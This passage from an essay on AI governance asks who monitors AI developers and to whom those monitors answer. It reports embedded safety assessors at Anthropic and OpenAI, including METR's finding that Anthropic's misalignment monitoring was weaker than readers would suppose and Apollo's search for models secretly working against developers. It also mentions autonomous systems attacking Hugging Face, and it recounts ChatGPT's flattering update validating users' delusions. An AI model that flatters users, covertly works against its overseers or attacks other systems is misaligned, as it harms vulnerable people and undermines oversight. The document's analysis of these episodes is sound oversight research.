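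INPO can increase the pressure on a company that doesn't improve. It spent years urging the Philadelphia Electric Company to fix its Peach Bottom plant. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a severe criticism of its management, and the top executives soon left. The regulator's power to close a plant clearly helped. But INPO can miss serious problems, as it did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid.

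AI developers lack most of the conditions that let nuclear companies police one another. Nuclear companies believed that another meltdown anywhere could shut down the whole industry, and the political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. In 1979 most of them also had regional monopolies, so they could show one another their control rooms without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same users and closely guard their training methods. They also disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion, whereas nuclear engineers broadly agree about what a safe reactor looks like. Chatbots don't need an operating licence in the US, so regulators can't threaten to revoke one.

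Child safety may be the exception. Developers largely agree that chatbots should not flirt with children, and the attorneys general who wrote to Meta after its rules leaked sent the same warning to a dozen other companies. If regulators routinely held the whole industry responsible in this way, developers would have a stronger reason to restrain the worst offender.

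## To whom do the monitors answer?

INPO's inspectors answer to the nuclear companies whose plants they inspect. This fits the wording of Ostrom's fourth principle, under which monitors are appropriators (users of the shared resource) or answer to them, but people who live near a reactor might prefer inspectors who answer to them instead. In Valencia, the farmers who had to follow the water rules were also the ones who lost out when somebody broke them, and the ditch-riders worked for those farmers. With AI, the rules apply to developers, while users and the public bear most of the effects, so a monitor "accountable to the governed" might answer to the companies or to the public.

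In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom deliberately limited herself to resources whose users could seriously harm one another but could not do major harm to outsiders. AI development falls outside that limit because developers can easily harm outsiders, such as a woman who has never used the image generator that makes a sexual picture of her.

### Two readings of "the governed"

On the first reading, developers are the appropriators and monitors should answer to them. Such monitors would understand the technology, and companies would have less reason to keep them out. Developers would also have some protection against a monitor who misread the evidence or abused the job, as a Japanese detective might have by demanding sake if nobody could stop him. But developers may all profit from something that harms their users. If every company gains when lonely people talk to chatbots for hours, a monitor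 that answers to the companies has little reason to object.

On the second reading, monitors should answer to the people who live with AI systems. Such a monitor would have a reason to object to chatbots that exploit loneliness, but users would struggle to supervise it. Hundreds of millions of people can't gather in one place to oversee a monitor. Most of them never see the evidence, so they can't tell a lazy monitor from one that looked hard and found nothing. They also disagree about abortion and immigration, so a monitor that checks for political slant will seem biased to some of them whatever it reports.

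Field studies can't settle which reading is better, because in the communities that Cox and colleagues reviewed, the people bound by the rules were generally also the people a breach would hurt. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the principle, because monitoring in Valencia protected the people who stood to lose their water. Developers still have a legitimate claim to a fair hearing and need some assurance that their competitors follow the rules too.

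In practice, most of the people who monitor AI developers answer first to somebody else, such as an employer or a donor.

| Monitor | Who pays | Who can correct or dismiss the monitor | What a developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Readers, advertisers, owners, some AI companies | Editors, owners, courts | Interviews, licensing fees |
| University researchers | Universities, governments, foundations, some AI companies | Employers, peer reviewers | Accounts, data, research credits |
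| Charities | Donors | Their boards, and donors who stop giving | Access, answers to questions |
| Public officials | Taxpayers | Voters, elected leaders, courts | Little, once a lawful demand arrives |
| Embedded assessors | Varies; METR and Transluce take no fee from developers | Their own organisations | Access, and permission to publish some evidence |

### Reporters, professors and officials

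Many news organisations now sell their work to the AI companies they cover. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the newspaper valued at more than $250 million over five years. Other publishers have the opposite conflict of interest. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so a damaging story about OpenAI could also help the Times in court.

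There is some evidence that licensing money does not stop news organizations from reporting critically on AI developers. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Reuters for news to use in its chatbot, and Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules the following year. Vox exposed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements less than two weeks before Vox's parent company announced a deal with OpenAI. But these are stories that editors chose to run, and outsiders rarely learn about the ones they drop.

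A developer may be able to stop a professor's research even though it can't fire her. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. Facebook said it did this to protect privacy, as an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required, but an FTC official replied that the agreement did not require this. AI companies have similar power over anyone who tests their models through an ordinary account, and some give researchers free credits that they could stop providing.

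Charities depend on donors, whose interests may be hard to trace. The research group Epoch AI lists its large donations in *Funders*, which shows that the foundation Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. That doesn't show that they influence Epoch's findings, but the list lets readers ask whether they do. Epoch was less open in 2024, when it built a mathematics test with OpenAI's money and gave the company access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only after the company had announced its results on the test, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more transparent.

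Public officials are the monitors who answer most directly to the public. Voters in 43 US states elect their attorney general, but they judge an attorney general on crime, fraud and much else, so few will base their vote on how the office treated a chatbot company. AI companies and their executives also spend money on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a group that opposes strict AI laws, and Anthropic gave $20 million to one that supports regulation. Voters have less influence over appointed regulators, who answer to whoever can remove them. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners.

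### Assessors inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They did so after news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives staff from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, much the same access as employees. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

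Anthropic compares the monitors to the examiners who work inside large banks. It argues that METR should see the evidence and publish its own conclusions, because Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety without helping criminals or competitors. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

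METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

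Anthropic could have vetoed that review, which METR had agreed to write under older terms, but it allowed publication and redacted nothing. The review is good evidence that METR's staff are willing to embarrass a company they depend on for access. It was also at least their second critical review of the year. In May, METR (2026) had found that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

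### When nobody else can check the monitor

METR has more access under the new terms, but so far it has been able to publish less of what it saw. On 5 November it released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

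The British House of Commons committee on business and science then tried to see the redacted material. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the missing information could help other AI developers and that Anthropic would not give it to the committee. She broadly agreed with METR's findings and accepted that the redactions made its work hard to verify.

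The refusal is a problem on the second reading of "the governed". Elected representatives could learn METR's conclusions, but they couldn't check whether METR had good reasons for them. They had to trust a monitor they had not appointed and could not replace. Anthropic's concern about competitors may well be genuine. A committee could perhaps have read the report in confidence, but White did not offer that.

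Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature. Her reasons are that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. An AI assessor therefore has to rely on judgement much more than an accountant, who can apply a published standard. If the evidence is also kept secret, other experts have little basis for challenging that judgement or developing better standards.

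### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI lets them publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI set out for such work in September included time to fix problems before publication. A delay can protect the public if the finding would help attackers. It is harder to justify if the finding is that a chatbot flatters its users, because they could protect themselves if they knew.

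The terms are clearest in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, the nonprofit's staff will examine how well OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes.

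That committee gives Transluce someone to appeal to above the managers whose work it is assessing. But the foundation is part of OpenAI's structure, so the public still depends on the company's directors to act on whatever Transluce has to leave out.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms prevent Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but they also give OpenAI some control over testimony it may not like.

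By contrast, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, produces its assessments mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

In September, Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded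 assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These assessors study safety much more than contested values. They look for deception, sabotage and weak monitoring, and none of the announced projects covers political slant or how a chatbot should discuss abortion. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest. An assessor with similar access could find out whether a company had knowingly trained its chatbot to flatter people, which outsiders can rarely prove.

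### How independent is METR?

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. An earlier policy, described by its founder, Beth Barnes, allowed employee donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding. The companies still give METR a large amount of free access to their models, which it needs for its research.

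Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that the free use is worth millions of dollars, that an organisation of about 35 people can't keep track of a company with thousands of employees, and that METR's staff are socially too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed strong social ties and a shared office building. Gyges also suspects that a $10 million grant to METR was an indirect gift from Coefficient Giving, but admits being unable to prove it.

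*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes another tie. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. People in the field told Curi that it has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to assessing models. Few people without that experience could do the work, but accountants face the same shortage of experts and still have to withdraw when a close relative holds a senior post at a client.

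The objection about dismissal is harder to answer. Anthropic can stop working with METR, whereas a bank can't expel a government examiner. An abrupt break would look bad after such a public promise, so METR probably has more security than its contract gives it. But a company could more quietly narrow the next project or choose a friendlier assessor. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected what it wrote, and that it left out some unflattering claims. That admission is more worrying than the friendships because it describes an effect on a published report.

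### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Monitors who have no agreement with a company can still face legal pressure from it. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used that case to send subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to nonprofits that had criticised the company. NBC News counted at least seven, including the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety.

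Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home in August while he and his wife were having dinner. It demanded, among other things, Encode's private communications about SB 53, the California safety bill, which the group supported. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while legislators were negotiating the bill.

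Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had itself entered the dispute by filing a brief supporting Musk. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the organisations that had joined Musk's side, and that subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

It was fair for OpenAI to ask whether a competitor was secretly paying for criticism, since that could do real damage. Musk had also openly given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. But Encode's messages about a state bill had little obvious connection with Musk's lawsuit. The subpoena seems even harder to justify for the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had not joined the lawsuit. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had demanded records of the group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees, and that insurers later refused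 to cover the group. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Monitoring cost Ostrom's irrigators very little, but a subpoena can make it expensive for a small charity, which may have to hire lawyers even if it hands over nothing. The largest companies can easily afford such costs, so subpoenas are mostly a threat to small charities.

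### Who should pay and choose the auditors?

One solution is for a public body to decide who is fit to audit AI developers. In 2022 the AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a national board to accredit auditors and secure their access to the systems they examine. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed a more market-based approach in which the state would license private organisations to certify AI developers. The original version would also have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Critics objected that developers could choose the most lenient certifier.

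The regulation of American company auditors offers a model for making AI auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for services other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and funded it through a compulsory levy, mostly on those companies. A similar levy on AI developers could pay for audits without letting a developer withdraw funding from an auditor that displeased it.

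An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such a change can make audits more honest. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that their measurements might be repeated. They were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment can't show how much the central fund contributed, because it changed several things at once, and pollution is much easier to measure than a chatbot's fairness.

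The main objection to these proposals is that a fully independent monitor is accountable to no one. If an auditor has guaranteed money and access and nobody can remove it, nobody can correct it when it is careless or biased. The US Supreme Court raised a similar concern about the accounting board in 2010, when it ruled that the members' two layers of protection from dismissal left the president unable to hold the board to account. The Court left the board in place but gave the Securities and Exchange Commission the power to remove its members at will.

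Public control has its own danger when monitors assess values. A government that accredits auditors of political slant could favour those who share its politics, and a government that can dismiss auditors at will could remove them after an inconvenient finding.

Splitting power over auditors among different bodies would probably work better than trying to free auditors from all outside control. A levy could fund the audits, a lottery could assign them to accredited auditors, and a court or tribunal could hear complaints from developers and users.

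## Does bad publicity cost an AI developer anything?

Monitors who are not public officials cannot fine AI developers. They can publicize what a company has done and hope that customers leave, staff resign or investors ask for better terms. Losses caused by publicity, without a formal order, are reputational sanctions.

People who stop dealing with a company after a scandal are usually protecting themselves. A bank that learns a borrower has falsified accounts will charge more for the next loan, because the borrower may lie again. Such reactions penalize a company only if the people it harmed trade with it, find out, and have somewhere else to go. A passenger who distrusts the only airline serving her town will probably keep flying with it.

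### What scandals cost other companies

Economists use share prices to estimate reputational losses. When news of misconduct breaks, they measure how far the company's shares fall compared with the rest of the market, then subtract fines, damages and similar costs. The remainder is roughly what investors expect the company to lose because others will no longer deal with it on the same terms.

That remainder can be very large. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers 585 American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. According to the University of Washington, for each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out,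 plus another $3.08. Legal penalties accounted for only 36 cents of the extra loss, and damaged reputation for $2.71.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' shares also fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties, which left almost nothing to attribute to reputation. According to a summary of the same name by the asset manager Mirova, the study had 478 violations but could document fines for only 148, so the estimate is rough. But *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the result and found the same pattern in newer data.

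*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines British financial firms, whose regulators publicly announced each case only once. Investors therefore learned of the offence and the fine together, which makes the fall in the share price easier to interpret. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they followed misconduct that hurt customers or investors, not outsiders.

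A family living downstream of a polluting factory can't take its business elsewhere, because it never bought anything from the factory. The factory's customers could switch on the family's behalf, but the product they buy is as good as before, so they would bear the trouble of switching while somebody else got the benefit. Ostrom's critics expected the same obstacle to stop villagers from punishing one another. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much heavier penalties for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers or investors.

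### Who can walk away from a chatbot?

If AI developers resemble these companies, a developer whose image generator makes a sexual picture of a stranger will probably lose few customers, because the person harmed isn't a customer. Flattery does harm customers, but many of them enjoy it. If a chatbot convinces someone that a foolish business plan is brilliant, that person may blame the market when the business fails.

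Few people regularly use a second chatbot, although alternatives exist and many are free. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from a firm that tracks app use, found that 86 per cent of American users regularly opened only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026. A person who leaves a chatbot also gives up habits and working methods built around it.

All three cases below involve OpenAI. Its shares were not publicly traded at the time, so nobody can repeat the economists' calculation for it. The best available evidence is what its users did and how the company responded.

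### The flattering update

OpenAI began releasing the flattering update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025. It had trained the update with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the ratings, together with other changes, probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

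OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for flattery, and the company set aside some expert testers' doubts because a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Managers overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone because testing showed that users kept coming back, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

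Complaints came quickly. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, as safety problems already could.

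The episode lasted less than a week, and OpenAI does not seem to have lost customers over it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and Altman put the figure at 800 million that October. The episode did embarrass the company. Willison found it notable that OpenAI had published a statement at all, and said several journalists had contacted him about the story. OpenAI was also watching its own data that weekend, so publicity probably hastened the withdrawal without being the only cause.

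The public outcry ended the most ridiculous behaviour but largely missed a worse problem. The New York Times later identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that nine of them were hospitalised and three died. An update that lasted a few days cannot account for all of these cases. One of the dead, the teenager Adam Raine, took his own life about two weeks before OpenAI released it. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, says that Altman and other leaders were receiving puzzling emails as early as March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

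Restoring the old version did not stop the flattery either. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and that fixing it would take more substantial changes to training. When Anthropic tested GPT-4o that summer, the model still flattered simulated users.

### The protest when GPT-4o was retired

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of the new model's improvements. Many users were furious. A student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and others wrote petitions and posted under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, reversing course within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

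OpenAI thus gave in to people who missed GPT-4o even faster than it had withdrawn the flattering update. The protesters may not have been very numerous, but many were subscribers, and losing them would cost OpenAI money straight away. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest and found that they came from only 381 accounts. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks.

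The protest pushed OpenAI back towards the behaviour that had embarrassed it in April. That October, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality more like what people had enjoyed in GPT-4o. If a developer loses customers when it makes its chatbot less ingratiating, it has a reputational incentive to do the wrong thing.

The protesters had some fair complaints, though. Without notice, OpenAI had taken away a product they were paying for, and some had built their creative work around it. Lai found that posts describing a loss of choice often framed it as a matter of users' rights. The resentment grew in September, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked.

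OpenAI handled the final retirement more carefully. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February and explained that it had brought the model back partly to give subscribers time to adapt (OpenAI, 2026). Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but out of 800 million users that was about 800,000 people, so the retirement still disappointed many.

Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not give in. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, so the campaign was still active. The users who cared most had become too small a share of the business to change the decision, and OpenAI said its newer models had by then improved enough to replace the old one.

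### The boycott of ChatGPT

A campaign called QuitGPT began in early February 2026, after reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated to a group supporting President Trump. It gained a much larger cause on 27 February, when Anthropic lost its contract with the US defence department in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI announced its own deal hours later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, valued the lost contract at up to $200 million. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the department had accepted limits similar to those Anthropic wanted, but many people saw OpenAI as profiting from a competitor's stand on principle.

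The most widely repeated figure comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times the number the day before. The number of Americans using the app fell 13 per cent that day and another 5 per cent on Sunday, but it was still only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier, so much of the drop was probably an ordinary weekend dip.

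Meanwhile, Claude reached the top of Apple's American download chart for the first time. One-star reviews of ChatGPT also multiplied, with more than 5,000 on 2 March alone, but a bad review takes little effort to write and does not show that the reviewer stopped using the app.

Later Sensor Tower figures show how the effect faded (Huang, 2026; *State of AI 2026*; a Futurism report; TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*).

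| Period in 2026 | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | US uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadruple in a day | Lee |
| 1–5 March | Claude gets more daily downloads than ChatGPT | Huang |
| 9–15 March | US uninstalls peak at about three times their average | Huang |
| March as a whole | Uninstalls are about five times as high as a year earlier | Futurism |
| April | Uninstalls are a little over twice as high as a year earlier | Futurism |
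| May | ChatGPT's app passes one billion monthly users worldwide | Huang |
| By June | Uninstalls have fallen closer to their average | TechRadar |

The surge in departures lasted weeks, but ChatGPT regained the lead in downloads on 6 March and has grown since. The gap with Claude stayed much narrower than before.

It is hard to say how much of Claude's gain came from the boycott. ChatGPT's share of daily American users among the leading chatbot apps had already fallen from 57 to 42 per cent between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), and Google's Gemini had gained the most. Apptopia credited Claude's rise largely to a better product and advertising, but it was writing in March, too early to see the boycott's effect. Huang thinks that many people who deleted ChatGPT switched to Claude.

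Both explanations may be partly right. Apptopia later compared how much time people spent with their original chatbot before and after they installed a second one. In most of the combinations it examined, they spent more time with the original afterwards. ChatGPT users who installed Claude were the exception and spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. The boycott may have given people a reason to try Claude, and they may have stayed because they liked it.

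The direct financial loss was probably small. The campaign's organisers claimed that more than 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions, though Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* notes that nobody had independently verified the number. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and had left for a year, OpenAI would have lost $168 million, while its annual revenue was then running at more than $20 billion. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* similarly called the boycott "a rounding error".

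The boycotters won a concession. Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported that he planned to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. But OpenAI kept the contract. By June it was preparing to offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. Caswell (2026) reported in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that QuitGPT was still urging people to delete the app that month, while OpenAI considered listing its shares.

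### Staff, investors and business customers

Employees can leave a developer, just as consumers can. Skilled AI researchers can easily find another job, and a developer that loses them may fall behind. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in March 2026 over the defence contract, saying that the company had announced it before defining the safeguards. Losing a senior employee harms a developer, but one resignation doesn't show that many others are leaving.

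Investors seem to have been less troubled. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at the end of March, a month after the defence deal. Investors had promised most of that money shortly before OpenAI announced the deal, so the round mainly shows that the backlash did not make them withdraw.

The effect on business customers is harder to judge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 as Anthropic gained ground in coding and among large companies. Some buyers may have preferred Anthropic's reputation, but a company choosing a coding tool cares a great deal about how well it writes code. OpenAI had also missed a user target at the end of 2025, before the boycott began.

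### Does the penalty fit the offence?

Publicity does well on some of the five tests of graduation. It can be very fast, as when users noticed the flattering update within days. After OpenAI withdrew the update, its only penalty was embarrassment, which is about right for a mild first step. Detection is much less reliable when the harm happens in private conversations, as it did in the mental health crises.

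Only some of the criticism was for breaking a known rule. Flattery broke a rule in OpenAI's own Model Spec, so the company had no reason to be surprised by the complaints. The people who objected to the defence contract and to the loss of GPT-4o were mostly applying their own standards, which may conflict on divisive subjects. eMarketer's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* cites an Ipsos poll in which 56 per cent of American consumers said they would prefer brands to stay neutral on political issues. Staying neutral is difficult for a company whose customer is the government.

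Publicity is worst at matching the penalty to the seriousness of the conduct. Of the three episodes, the contract produced the clearest loss of users, although it didn't change how ChatGPT treated them. The announcement was a single dramatic event with a well-known competitor on the other side, and users could respond easily by deleting an app. Reports linking ChatGPT to hospitalisations and deaths emerged one family at a time, and no comparable surge in users leaving seems to have followed.

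QuitGPT's first complaint helped to amplify its second, because the campaign already had organisers, a website and followers when the contract gave it a new grievance. But most users do not keep track of a company's offences, and new users may never have heard of them. Uninstalls also fell back towards normal while OpenAI was expanding its military work. Graduated sanctions are supposed to ease when a company improves its conduct, but here the pressure eased mostly with time.

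### When publicity leads to formal action

Publicity may matter more for the official and legal action it prompts. Reuters' story about Meta's chatbot rules led to a Senate investigation within days. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. Newspaper coverage of the first cases can help other families recognise what happened to a relative and find a lawyer.

Research on other industries supports this view. Regulators had targeted every company in the accounting study, as well as the British firms, so investors were reacting to an official accusation or finding, not just gossip. An AI developer accused only in screenshots can dispute them or say it has fixed the problem. Polluters' losses came almost entirely from legal penalties, and the same is probably true for developers whose AI systems harm people who never chose to use them.

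Officials who act on headlines may miss harm that the press overlooks. Formal action is also slow. OpenAI took days to withdraw the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, while a lawsuit can take years. But a court, unlike a reporter, can order a company to hand over internal messages and test results, which may show whether its managers knew about the harm.

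## What have app stores and other gatekeepers done about AI apps that break their rules?

App stores can penalise an AI developer much faster than a court can, because they can reject an app without a judge's permission. Apple and Google run the stores that supply most phone apps outside China, and developers have to accept their rules to be listed.

### What an app store can do

An app store's mildest penalty is to reject an update. The developer can't release the new version until it fixes what the reviewers objected to, but the old version usually stays in the store. The store can also warn the developer privately, or require a higher age rating so that parental controls block the app for children. Removing the app stops new downloads, though people who already have it can usually keep using it. The heaviest penalty is to close the developer's account, which removes all its apps from the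 store.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* allow the company to remove an app without notice if, for example, people mainly use it for pornography or bullying. They also allow a developer that has lost its account to send Apple a written plan for improvement, and Apple may restore the account once it has confirmed the changes.

In June 2026 Apple set out a sequence of penalties for apps that carry users' content, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Apple first asks developers to remove the offending content and explain how they will do better. Depending on the answer, Apple may remove the app until the developer can show improvement. For "egregious or repeated behavior", Apple may immediately remove the app and expel the developer from its developer programme. As written, these rules are very close to Ostrom's fifth principle,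 which calls for graduated sanctions.

### What the rules say about AI

Some of Apple's rules are very broad. They prohibit content that is "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" or "just plain creepy", and Apple tells developers that they will know the line when they cross it. This wording lets Apple act against things nobody foresaw, but it does little to help developers predict what Apple will punish.

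The ban on pornography is clearer. In October 2026 Apple extended its moderation rule to cover intimate images made without the subject's consent, including those made with AI. Apps must now prevent such images as well as remove them. The change appears in *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a news page for app makers.

Google holds developers responsible for whatever their AI apps generate. Its Google Play policy requires these apps to block prohibited content and let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Google also bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank.

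These rules deal mostly with sex, violence, hatred and deception. Apple's safety rules don't mention flattery, and on politics the company says it supports "all points of view" if apps treat users who disagree with respect. Since 16 November 2026, Apple has required developers who update an app to declare whether it includes a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Such apps get a minimum age rating of 18. Apple relies on developers to answer honestly, but a false answer would break its rules.

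### Apple's private threat to Grok

In January 2026 people were using Grok to make sexual images of real women and children and posting them on X, Elon Musk's social network. Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem.

In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, the senators said that ignoring X's conduct would undermine Apple and Google's claims in court that their app stores were safer than downloading apps directly. They also accused the companies of unequal treatment. After pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, both had quickly removed apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement.

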